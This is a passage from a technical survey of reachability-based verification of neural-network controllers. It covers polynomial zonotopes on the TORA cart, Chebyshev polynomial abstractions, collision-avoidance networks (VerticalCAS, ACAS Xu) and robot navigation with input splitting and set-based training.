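The 2019 study also tested a smaller controller, with three layers, and two larger ones, with seven and ten. The results were uncertain in one of the ten ranges for the three-layer controller, three for the seven-layer controller and five for the ten-layer controller. The study's simulations found no violations for any controller, even when the lead car started 20 metres closer than in the ten ranges. The uncertain results therefore probably reflect a looser enclosure for deeper networks, although Tran and colleagues suggest that the larger controllers may be less safe.

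The competition's scenario is an easy test of the controller. Even if the ego car just held its speed of 30.2 m/s, it would be at least 67 metres behind the lead car after five seconds, about 15 metres more than the rule requires. In the 2020 scenario, a car that held its speed would hit the lead car in the slower cases. The 2026 proofs rule out sudden acceleration towards the lead car, but they give almost no evidence that the controller brakes well in an emergency.

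## A cart with a rotating arm: polynomial zonotopes

Cruise control leaves a verifier plenty of room for error. A cart with a rotating arm, known as TORA (translational oscillations by a rotational actuator), leaves much less. A spring ties the cart to a wall, and the cart slides without friction. Inside it a weighted arm turns about an axis, and the controller sets the arm's angular acceleration u. With x₁ and x₂ for the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ for the arm's angle and angular velocity, the equations are

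ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃,  ẋ₃ = x₄,  ẋ₄ = u.

The controller has three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and a control period of one second. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the system starts in a box 0.1 wide in each of the four variables, and all four must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

The cart's limit is easy to verify because the arm can change the size of the cart's oscillation, √(x₁² + x₂²), by at most 0.1 per second. That size starts below 1, so the cart cannot exceed the limit in the first ten seconds, whatever the controller does.

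The arm is harder because it has no spring or friction, so only the controller keeps it in range. If the command were off by 0.01 in every period and nothing corrected the error, the angle would be off by 2 after 20 periods, which is the full distance from zero to the limit. The controller corrects such errors, but its corrections depend on the state, so an analysis that loses the link between state and command cannot account for them.

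### Sets with curved edges

CORA analyses such loops with polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define them as sets of the form

{c + Σ_i (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · α_p^E_pᵢ) gᵢ + Σ_j βⱼhⱼ : −1 ≤ α_k ≤ 1, −1 ≤ βⱼ ≤ 1}.

The centre is c. The vectors gᵢ are the dependent generators. They share the factors α₁ to α_p, and the weight of each generator is a product of powers of these factors. The exponent matrix E lists the powers, with one column per dependent generator and one row per shared factor. The vectors hⱼ are the independent generators, and each has its own factor βⱼ, as in an ordinary zonotope.

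Kochdumper and Althoff give an example with centre (4, 4), dependent generators (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2), independent generator (1, 0), and the exponent matrix

```
E =  1  0  3
     0  1  1
```

The third column means that the weight of (2, 2) is α₁³α₂. The set therefore consists of the points

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0).

In the plot, each row shows the set at one value of the second coordinate.

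```
8 |                                #########
7 |                          ############
6 |                ###################
5 |      ##########################
4 |#############################
3 |     #####################
2 |        ###############
1 |          ##########
0 |        #########
  +-----------------------------------------
   0       2       4       6       8       10
```

The set is not convex, because it contains (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint, (1, 2). To enclose it in an ordinary zonotope, one can give the generator (2, 2) a free weight instead of α₁³α₂. The zonotope's first coordinate then ranges from −2 to 10, although the minimum in the original set is 0.

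Althoff introduced an earlier version in 2013 that stored a generator for every product of factors up to a chosen degree. It needed 30,045,015 generators to represent the one-term set α₁·…·α₁₉·α₂₀¹⁰, while the sparse version needs one.

As with stars and zonotopes, an affine map changes only the centre and the generators. Every dependent factor has an identifying number, so an algorithm can tell when two sets depend on the same factor. Adding the sets with their shared factors preserves this dependency, which the ordinary sum loses because it gives the factors new numbers.

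Polynomial zonotopes can also represent any bounded polytope and any set described by a Taylor model. A tool that uses them throughout can therefore avoid the conversion in which JuliaReach loses the curvature of its sets. However, finding the exact range of a coordinate requires maximising a polynomial, which takes too long to do for every neuron.

### One polynomial per neuron

To pass a polynomial zonotope through a ReLU layer, Kochdumper and colleagues replace each unstable neuron with a quadratic polynomial and a bound on its error:

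1. Apply the weights and biases, which is exact.
2. Find quick lower and upper limits, l and u, for each neuron's input z. Terms whose powers are all even lie between 0 and 1 times their generator, and all other terms between −1 and 1 times theirs.
3. If l < 0 < u, choose a quadratic g(z) = a₁z² + a₂z + a₃ that stays close to max(0, z) between l and u.
4. Bound the difference between max(0, z) and g(z). On each side of zero the difference is itself a quadratic, so its extremes lie at l, 0, u or a point where its slope is zero.
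5. Evaluate g on the set. Squaring multiplies the generators in pairs and adds their exponents, so the result is again a polynomial zonotope.
6. Add the error bound as an independent generator, and reduce the order if the set has become too large.

Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [−2, 2]. The best quadratic is

z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8.

The quadratic is 1/8 too high at −2, 0 and 2, and 1/8 too low at −1 and 1. Because the error reaches its maximum size five times with alternating signs, no other quadratic or cubic has a smaller maximum error. The parallelogram rule for ordinary zonotopes has a maximum error of 1/2 on the same range.

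Kochdumper and colleagues do not compute this best quadratic. One of their methods is a formula for the g that has zero value and zero slope at l and passes through (u, u). Here it gives z²/8 + z/2 + 1/2, with an error of 1/4 after centring. Another is a least-squares fit to ten evenly spaced samples, with an error of about 0.15 here. The fit is better for this neuron, but they report that the formula usually gives tighter results for ReLU networks.

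### The two neurons again

In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and the two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. With the best quadratic for both, the sum of their outputs is

y = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + x₁ + 1/4 + β₁/8 + β₂/8.

Squaring z₁ produces the term 2x₁x₂, and squaring z₂ produces −2x₁x₂. These terms cancel because both neurons' polynomials use the same factors. The smallest value of y is −0.5, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, and the largest is 2.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ±1.

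| Method | Error per neuron | Range of y | Range of y − x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Star relaxation | triangle | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| Zonotope | ±1/2 | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| Polynomial zonotope, formula | ±1/4 | [−0.75, 2.5] | [0, 1.5] |
| Polynomial zonotope, best quadratic | ±1/8 | [−0.5, 2.5] | [0, 1.5] |

The star relaxation still gives a tighter lower bound on y, because its triangles exclude negative outputs. For y − x₁, the kind of combination that matters in a control loop, the polynomial zonotope gives tighter bounds without solving a linear program.

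The table gives the true ranges of these sets. The quick limits from step 2 would put y in [−1, 2.5], because step 2 allows x₁ = −1 and x₁² = 0 at the same time. A polynomial zonotope can therefore be tighter than the limits an algorithm computes from it, and loose limits lead to larger errors at the next layer's neurons.

### State and command in one set

After the set passes through the network, the command u is a polynomial in the same factors as the state. Kochdumper and colleagues add a row for u under the rows for x₁ to x₄ and keep a single exponent matrix, so each state stays paired with its own command, apart from the approximation errors. For the next second, CORA treats u as a fifth state variable, as JuliaReach does. It computes the flowpipe by replacing the plant's equations with polynomials plus a bounded remainder, then drops the row for u and starts the next period. After 20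 periods, the arm's angle is still partly a polynomial in the system's starting position within the box.

The one-variable loop from the braking example shows the benefit. There x⁺ = x + u, u = −0.5·max(0, x), and x starts in [−1, 1]. With x = α, the best quadratic on this range gives

u = −α/4 − α²/4 − 1/32 + β/32,

x⁺ = 3α/4 − α²/4 − 1/32 + β/32.

This single set covers [−1.0625, 0.5], close to the exact range of [−1, 0.5], which required a split when using star sets. Treating state and command as independent gave the wider range [−1.5, 1].

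### How order reduction breaks the link

Squaring makes the sets grow quickly. The cart's starting box has four factors, so the first hidden layer produces at most 14 dependent generators, for the four factors and their ten products. All 100 neurons share these, but each unstable neuron adds an independent generator for its error. If all 100 are unstable, the squaring in the second layer turns the 100 independent generators into 6,550:

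100 + 14·100 + 100·101/2 = 6,550.

The second layer's own errors add another 100. The third layer would then produce more than 22 million, so the algorithm has to reduce the order along the way.

Order reduction encloses the shortest generators in a box with new factors. In an ordinary zonotope this only enlarges the set, but in a polynomial zonotope it can also replace a term that depends on the state with one that does not. In the example above, suppose the reduction removes the term −α²/4 from x⁺. The new term covers the same interval, from −1/4 to 0, but does not depend on α, so the upper limit of x⁺ rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

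The range of x⁺ widens to [−1.5625, 1.25] if the reduction removes both α terms from u before the algorithm joins u to the state. This is wider than the range from treating state and command as independent, because the reduction also removes the dependence between the terms within u.

A higher limit on the number of generators preserves more of the link but takes more time. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest linear approximations as another way to limit growth in deep networks, because these approximations create no products. In a test on the ACAS Xu networks, they used quadratics in the first two layers and linear functions in the other four.

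### The first results

In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues used polynomial zonotopes to verify the cart with a ReLU controller in 13 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for Sherlock and 2,040 for JuliaReach. Their method was also faster than JuliaReach on the unicycle (3 seconds against 93) and the airplane (7 against 29), but slower on cruise control (2 against 1).

The times for the other tools came from earlier papers, so the tools' developers had chosen the settings, but the computers differed. Hardware could explain the small differences in time, but hardly a factor of more than 150 on the cart.

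The comparison also covered controllers with sigmoid and tanh neurons. Two of these steer the same cart. Polynomial zonotopes verified each in one second, while Verisig 2.0, a tool based on Taylor models, took 83 and 70 seconds. However, polynomial zonotopes failed on one small tanh problem that POLAR, another Taylor-model tool, solved in three seconds.

### Raising the degree where it matters

*Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) automates the choice between linear functions and higher-degree polynomials. The algorithm starts with a linear function for every neuron. If the enclosure intersects the unsafe set, the algorithm raises the degree in one layer and tries again, until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It never splits the set, which in a control loop avoids having to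 pass extra sets through the network in each later period.

To choose the layer, the algorithm gives each neuron a score:

score = error bound × sensitivity.

The sensitivity measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's outputs, so a large error in a neuron that barely affects them gets a low score. The algorithm computes the sensitivity from derivatives at a random point of the input set. It then combines the scores within each layer and refines the layer with the highest total. Refining only the neurons with high scores would save little, because all neurons in a layer share an exponent matrix and the highest degree determines its size.

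Ladner and Althoff compared this score with simpler ones on ten random sigmoid networks of each depth. Its advantage appeared only in the deeper networks. With seven activation layers, it gave the smallest output set on nine of the ten networks. With only two, it was best on one, while random scores were best or tied for best on five.

The quick limits on a neuron's input can be loose here too. Ladner and Althoff give the example α₁ − α₁α₂², which always lies in [−1, 1] but has quick limits of −2 and 2. A higher degree creates more terms of this kind, so the limits can loosen even as the polynomials fit more closely. The algorithm therefore keeps the tightest limits from all earlier rounds. In the first round, every neuron has a linear approximation, so for a box of inputs the sets are ordinary zonotopes and their limits are exact.

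Higher degrees also force more order reduction. With a cap of one million generators, the algorithm must reduce a set to about 1,000 generators before a quadratic layer and to about 100 before a cubic one. At some point, the reduction loses more accuracy than the better polynomial adds. In the experiments on random networks, this eventually made the sets blow up in size.

In the closed-loop test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller had to climb to a target altitude and stay there. With linear functions alone, the enclosure grew too large for a proof within a few control periods. Refining the first activation layer once was enough for a proof, which took 296 seconds, compared with 1,533 seconds for POLAR. The algorithm chose the degrees for the starting set and used them for the whole flight, so it did not have to repeat the search in every period.

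### The cart in 2026

In this year's competition, three tools verified the ReLU cart, all on the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues also report results for the quadrotor:

| Tool | ReLU cart | Pieces of the starting box | Quadrotor | Pieces of the starting box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 12 | 3,466 s | 1,024 |
| CORA | 9.0 s | no split reported | 33 s | no split reported |
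| JuliaReach | 65.6 s | 240 | unknown | no split reported |

JuliaReach analysed its 240 pieces one after another at 0.27 seconds each, about 65 seconds in total. The same analysis took 232 seconds in 2025, and most of the improvement came from a rewrite of the tool's Taylor-model libraries.

CROWN-Reach handles the cart with linear bounds on the network instead of curved approximations of the neurons. It splits the starting box into four pieces along the position and three along the velocity, and finishes three times faster than CORA.

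On the quadrotor, CORA is about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach. The quadrotor has six uncertain state variables at the start, compared with the cart's four, and each ranges over an interval 0.8 wide, eight times wider than the cart's. CROWN-Reach needs 1,024 pieces to cover this starting box, and JuliaReach can prove the requirement only for a box 100 times narrower in every direction. Linear bounds with splitting therefore work well for a small starting box, but the number of pieces grows quickly as the box gets larger or has more dimensions. Polynomial zonotopes have the advantage for those boxes.

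### Chebyshev polynomials instead of Taylor polynomials

Most tools approximate nonlinear functions with Taylor polynomials, which match a function's value and derivatives at one point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces them with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over a whole interval. The rest of the method is unchanged, so any difference in the results comes from the polynomials.

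The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−x) shows why the choice can matter. It is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±πi. A Taylor series around 0 converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point, even for real x. Beyond x = π, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar give the largest errors on the interval [−4, 4]:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
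| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid itself only ranges from 0 to 1, so all three Taylor results are useless.

Xie and Alanwar prove a general version of this. Suppose the nearest points to the interval's centre where the function becomes infinite are a non-real pair at distance d. For high degrees N, a Taylor polynomial can meet an error tolerance ε only if the interval's half-width is at most about d·ε^(1/N), which is less than d when ε is below 1. A Chebyshev polynomial can meet the tolerance on an interval of any width, and for wide intervals the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width.

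The result matters most for controllers that use a steep sigmoid as a smooth switch, or gate, between two modes. Making the gate ten times steeper brings the complex points ten times closer. They are closest when the interval is centred on the switch, so Taylor polynomials work worst where the controller switches modes. Plants with fractions in their equations have the same problem. For example, 1/(1 + x²) becomes infinite at x = ±i.

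One test used an oscillator with damping of this form. From a suitably chosen starting set, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17, while the Chebyshev enclosure lasted all 100 steps and proved the requirement. But the largest starting sets the two methods could handle differed by only 11 to 22 percent. Near the Chebyshev method's limit, splitting the starting set in two was enough for the Taylor method to succeed.

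The gain may be even smaller for CORA, which usually gets its neuron polynomials from a least-squares fit over the whole interval. Kochdumper and colleagues had already found that this works better than Taylor polynomials for sigmoid and tanh neurons. The change would mainly affect how CORA approximates the plant.

ReLU networks gain nothing, because an unstable neuron's function has a corner inside the interval, and no polynomial fits a corner well. On [−2, 2], the smallest possible error of a degree-n polynomial is roughly 0.28/n, so even degree 10 leaves an error of about 0.028. Xie and Alanwar found no difference between the two methods on a ReLU controller in a closed loop, and Chebyshev polynomials did slightly worse on single ReLU layers.

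The cart's equations also leave little room for improvement. Their only nonlinear term is sin x₃, and the sine is finite at every complex number. Xie and Alanwar show that, for such functions, Chebyshev polynomials can at most double the width of the interval.

For the cart's sigmoid and tanh controllers, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods agree to eight digits on the competition's starting sets and differ only on much larger ones. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor method fails once the starting box is 76 times its original width, and the Chebyshev method fails at 102 times. With the tanh controller, they fail at 108 and 181 times, respectively. These proofs apply to a step-by-step numerical approximation of the cart's motion, whereas CORA's proofs cover the differential equations themselves.

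## Vertical collision avoidance: switching between networks

In the control loops described above, the network outputs a number, such as an acceleration, that changes gradually with the state. A collision-avoidance system instead selects one instruction from a short list, so two almost identical states can lead to opposite manoeuvres. In the systems below, the instruction also determines which network runs next.

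### Nine advisories, nine networks

VerticalCAS is a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) modelled it loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. Three numbers describe the encounter: the intruder's altitude h relative to the own aircraft, the own aircraft's climb rate v, and the time τ until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

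In the competition's version, the pilot responds to each advisory with one of up to three accelerations, where g is 32.2 ft/s²:

| Advisory | Meaning | Possible accelerations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COC | clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| DNC | do not climb | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| DND | do not descend | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| DES1500 | descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| CL1500 | climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
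| SDES1500, SDES2500 | strengthen the descent to at least that rate | −g/3 |
| SCL1500, SCL2500 | strengthen the climb to at least that rate | g/3 |

A pilot who already complies with a repeated advisory keeps the current climb rate. The rates are in feet per minute, as Julian and Kochenderfer give them. Sasaki and colleagues print them in feet per second, but the aircraft would then climb faster than the speed of sound.

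There are nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each takes h, v and τ as inputs, has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and outputs a score for every advisory. The highest score wins, whereas in ACAS Xu the lowest does. Once the pilot has chosen an acceleration a, the state one second later is

h⁺ = h − v − a/2,  v⁺ = v + a,  τ⁺ = τ − 1,

with v in feet per second. (The competition report has a plus sign in the last equation, but τ counts down.)

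### Cutting the output set by the winning score

Suppose a star describes the network's possible scores: y = c + Vα, with a predicate on α. Advisory i wins where yᵢ is at least as large as each of the other eight scores. In terms of the weights, this means

(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)·α ≤ cᵢ − cⱼ  for every other advisory j,

where Vᵢ is the row of V for advisory i. The algorithm adds these eight inequalities to the predicate and drops the piece if it is empty. Otherwise it traces the piece back to the states that receive advisory i, in the same way as it traces violations in ACAS Xu. With the acceleration fixed, the motion over the next second is an affine map, so the piece remains an exact star. It then goes to the network for advisory i.

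For example, let v = −19.5 ft/s and h = −131 + 2α, with α between −1 and 1. Suppose only two advisories are in contention, COC with a score of 0.5 − 0.2α and CL1500 with a score of 0.4 + 0.2α. The two score ranges overlap, so an analysis using only the ranges has to follow both advisories from every state. The cut shows that CL1500 is chosen exactly where α ≥ 0.25, or h ≥ −130.5. With the middle acceleration for each advisory, the CL1500 piece moves to altitudes between −115.7 and −114.2 and the COC piece to altitudes between −113.5 and −111. The pieces touched before the decision but now have a gap between them, which a single convex set would have to include.

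If the network analysis relaxes neurons instead of splitting them, the pieces can overlap. The algorithm then follows some states under advisories that the network would never give them. This is sound, but it adds branches. Ordinary zonotopes generally cannot store the cuts. A zonotope tool can check whether the network gives the same advisory throughout the set. If it cannot confirm this, it has to divide the set or follow several advisories from the whole set.

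### What the pilot's choice adds

Suppose every set splits between two advisories each second, and each advisory allows three accelerations. One set becomes six after one second, 36 after two and about 60 million after ten. A fixed rule for choosing the acceleration would reduce the ten-second total to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. If the accelerations still vary but no set ever splits between advisories, the total is 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

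After two seconds of COC, the nine possible sequences of accelerations lead from the same starting state to nine different altitudes, so the branches do not simply merge again. Strengthened advisories slow the growth in the number of branches because they leave the pilot only one acceleration.

In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (2021), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues search such branches in parallel and stop at the first violation. They exactly encode the networks and the motion as mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs with some whole-number variables. For each neuron, a variable that is 0 or 1 fixes the sign of the input. The method works best for finding violations within a few steps.

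### Four starting climb rates

In the competition, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the own aircraft, which is descending towards it. The previous advisory is COC and τ is 25 seconds. After each of the first ten seconds, the altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. Tools that cannot handle all the choices efficiently may assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always chooses the one that brings the own aircraft closer to the intruder. The organisers call the second rule the worst case.

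The last column below is calculated by hand. It gives the smallest vertical separation at any whole second if the own aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and accelerates upwards at g/3 from the first second. This acceleration is the strongest response any advisory allows.

| Starting climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst case | Separation with the strongest climb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
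| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified | 111.5 ft |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified | 105.5 ft |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified | 99.5 ft |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified | 91.8 ft |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts. JuliaReach ran only the four cases with the middle rule, and it agrees on those. No run took longer than 0.4 seconds, partly because only the altitude varies at the start, by four feet. CROWN-Reach checks that a single advisory is selected for the whole set, so it does not need to split the set. CORA and JuliaReach do not support switching controllers, so their developers wrote special programs for this problem.

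The pilot could choose the same accelerations as a fixed rule, so a run that breaks the requirement under either rule also breaks the full requirement. The full requirement is therefore false for the three steeper descents, including −22.5, where the middle rule gave "verified". A proof under a fixed rule does not prove the full requirement, because it covers only one acceleration per advisory. At −19.5 the full requirement is neither proved nor disproved, even though both rules passed. The worst-case rule is based only on the next second, and an acceleration that seems safer now might lead to a state where the network gives a worse advisory.

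The last column shows that most of the falsified verdicts would occur whatever the networks advised. At −28.5, no advisory can meet the requirement from any of the starting altitudes, because even the strongest climb starts too late and the own aircraft cannot descend through the 200-foot forbidden band within one second. At −25.5, the same is true of starts less than about 129.5 feet above the intruder. Only the worst-case result at −22.5 is due to the networks' advisories, since strengthened climb advisories from the start would have kept the aircraft more than 105 feet apart.

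None of the violations is a near mid-air collision either. After ten seconds τ is still 15, so the aircraft remain horizontally separated for at least another 15 seconds.

### Proofs for whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer had already analysed VerticalCAS up to the moment the aircraft meet. They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory the networks could give within each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 processor-hours. They then started with all cells at τ = 40 and a previous advisory of COC. For each second, they computed the altitudes and climb rates the aircraft could reach from each cell and marked every cell that overlapped them.

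The number of cells is fixed, and branches merge when they enter the same cell. The drawback is that the analysis then treats the whole cell as reachable. The enclosure was still tight enough to prove that no near mid-air collision occurs, and the proof allows any acceleration within the pilot's ranges, not just three values. The proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2 or react up to three seconds late. A late pilot can keep following outdated advisories while the system reverses its advice. Forbidding more than one reversal restores the proof. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer also prove the safety of networks that give horizontal advisories.

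Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit. They start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state and is already proved safe for unlimited time, and then check that the network always chooses a permitted action. This check involves only single evaluations of the network, so sets do not accumulate over time. For VerticalCAS, they prove safety in some scenarios and find regions of counterexamples in others. These counterexamples do not necessarily contradict the earlier proof, which covers only encounters that begin 40 seconds out with COC and may never enter those regions.

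### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

Most studies evaluate the ACAS Xu networks in isolation. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) analyses the full control loop for two aircraft at the same altitude. This case uses five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. Every two seconds, the system directs the own aircraft to fly straight or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Both aircraft keep a constant speed and the intruder flies straight. The motion and the formulas that convert positions into the networks' distance and angle inputs are nonlinear.

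In all ten of the study's test encounters, the aircraft are on a collision course. The encounters include head-on approaches, tail chases and approaches from either side. The own aircraft's starting position is uncertain by 5,000 feet to the left or right and 200 feet forwards or backwards, while the speeds and headings are known exactly.

If an algorithm records the possible advisories without recording which set each belongs to, it has to combine every set with every advisory. In the paper's example, where each set can lead to two advisories, this produces 781,250 sets over ten steps. Pairing each set with its own advisories reduces the number to 512.

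Both NNV and nnenum verified all ten encounters. NNV took 140,819 seconds (about 39 hours) on average, and nnenum took 172 seconds. The paper describes nnenum as about four orders of magnitude faster, but these times differ by a factor of about 800, or almost three orders of magnitude.

Part of the difference is that NNV divides the starting region in advance, while nnenum splits a set only where its quick relaxation allows more than one advisory. According to an earlier version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, the number of splits stays manageable because each one produces smaller sets, which are less likely to need splitting later. In that version, NNV handled position errors of only 100 feet, and in one tail chase it ran out of memory unless the position was uncertain in just one direction.

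The tools also treat the motion differently. NNV adds the distance and the two angles to the six original state variables and uses CORA to enclose the nonlinear motion of all nine. nnenum derives a local linear model from numerical simulations within each set. The paper describes no bound on this model's error, so nnenum's verdicts are less rigorous than NNV's.

Small numerical differences can matter when the controller chooses between discrete advisories. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter in both tools. In most encounters the positions agreed almost perfectly, but in one tail chase they differed by up to about 1,100 feet. The tools had given different advisories at one step, possibly because their solvers or plant models differ slightly.

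Checking safety only at decision times could also miss a violation here. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft approach each other at 1,200 feet per second, so they close 2,400 feet between decisions, and the forbidden zone is only 1,000 feet across. NNV can compute the reachable sets between decisions, although the comparison with nnenum shows only those at decision times. According to the paper, the aircraft always stayed much farther apart than the 500-foot limit.

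### Collisions outside the ten tests

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched a much larger range of encounters, covering every speed and direction the system should handle. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, and let the system decide once a second.

An advisory fixes the turn rate for a second, and at a fixed turn rate the positions and velocities obey linear equations. Star sets can therefore track the motion exactly, forwards or backwards in time. Bak and Tran covered all near-collisions with 1,267,200 star sets and traced them back second by second. They rounded the state to a grid before each network evaluation, so they only had to run the networks on grid points, not on sets.

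The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and simulations without the rounding confirmed it. In one encounter, the own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. On average, 17 of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude ended in a near-collision. This rarity helps explain why all ten tests passed.

Bak and Tran proved safety for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the system with rounding and only at one-second intervals. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system.

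In another encounter, the command jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed directly behind the own aircraft, where the angle changes from −180 to 180 degrees. The aircraft had hardly moved relative to each other, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause.

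## Robot navigation: splitting the initial set and training for verification

Developers of a new controller can train it to be easier to verify, an option that researchers verifying the existing ACAS Xu networks don't have. Sasaki and colleagues describe a benchmark for measuring the effect of such training. A small robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal under either of two controllers, one trained in the usual way and one trained on sets of states. Most tools have to split the set of initial states for at least one of the controllers.

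### One robot, two controllers

The robot has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed ν, with

ẋ = ν cos θ,  ẏ = ν sin θ,  θ̇ = u₁,  ν̇ = u₂.

Every 0.2 seconds the controller sets a turning rate u₁ and an acceleration u₂, both between −1 and 1. The robot starts at rest with heading zero and with x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1. After six seconds, or 30 control periods, x and y must both be between −0.5 and 0.5. The robot must never enter the obstacle, a square where x and y are both between 1 and 2. The obstacle is on the straight line from the start to the goal.

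Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer, which keeps the commands within their limits. The standard controller comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues describe training the other on whole sets. They call this "adversarial training", though the term usually means training on individual worst-case inputs.

The position does not appear on the right-hand side of the equations. If all starting states received the same commands, the starting square would move without changing size and would fit easily into the goal, which is five times as wide. The true reachable set can therefore grow only because the controller gives different commands to different starting positions. If two robots keep the same constant heading but their accelerations differ by 0.1 throughout, their relative position changes by 1.8 units in six seconds, and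 the goal is only one unit wide. An analysis that overestimates the range of commands by 0.1 can make the enclosure grow just as much.

### Cutting the starting square

If several pieces cover the initial set and the requirement holds for each piece, it holds for the whole set. The cuts add no error, and the analyses of the pieces can run in parallel. These cuts happen once, before the first control period, whereas splitting at neuron boundaries can continue in every period.

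Smaller pieces reduce the error in the network. Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [−1, 3] on the whole square, so the parallelogram around its graph is 0.75 high. Cutting the square into five strips, each covering a fifth of that range, leaves only one strip where the neuron is unstable. The input there lies in [−0.2, 0.6], and the parallelogram is 0.15 high.

They also reduce the error in the plant analysis. The remainder of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the set's size, so halving every side cuts it to about a quarter. Smaller errors in the early periods keep the sets smaller in later periods, which reduces the later errors too.

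The drawback of splitting is that the number of parts in each dimension multiplies to give the total number of pieces. For the standard controller, CROWN-Reach divides the x-range into 40 parts and the y-range into 16, giving 640 pieces. This is manageable because the starting heading and speed are known exactly. If they also varied and needed 16 parts each, there would be 163,840 pieces.

Other benchmarks have needed similar grids. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists 35 × 40 = 1,400 pieces for NNV on a pendulum with two state variables, and 4 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 768 on the tanh controller of the cart with a rotating arm. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach gets its 1,024 pieces by cutting only four of the six uncertain variables, three into eight parts and one into two. Cutting all six into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces.

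### Uniform grids and recursive splitting

CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into a uniform grid, so all the pieces can be analyzed in parallel. But every piece has to be as small as the hardest part of the set requires. Someone also has to choose the grid beforehand, and the published running times do not include failed attempts.

CORA splits the standard controller's initial set recursively, as in branch and bound, cutting a piece only if the proof for that piece fails. Suppose only one corner of a square needs pieces an eighth as wide as the square. A uniform grid of that size has 64 pieces. A method that cuts each failed piece into four needs 13 analyses: one for the whole square and four at each of the three smaller sizes, since only the corner piece is cut again. If every part of the square needed the smallest size, however, recursion would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 analyses, 21 of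 them wasted. Sasaki and colleagues do not report how CORA chooses its cuts or how many pieces it needed.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) point out in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* that recursive splitting takes exponential time in the worst case. They instead train networks that a verifier can check without splitting.

### Training on sets

Ordinary training passes one input through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Koller and colleagues do the same with a zonotope:

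1. Put a box of radius ε around the training input and write it as a zonotope.
2. Pass the zonotope through the network, enclosing each unstable ReLU in the usual parallelogram. The result is an output zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G.
3. Compute the loss (1 − τ)·L(t, c) + (τ/ε)·‖G‖/n. Here L is the ordinary loss for the correct answer t, n is the number of outputs, and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries of G. The setting τ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the size of the set counts.
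4. Differentiate the loss with respect to the centre and every generator, and send these gradients back through the layers.
5. Update the weights.

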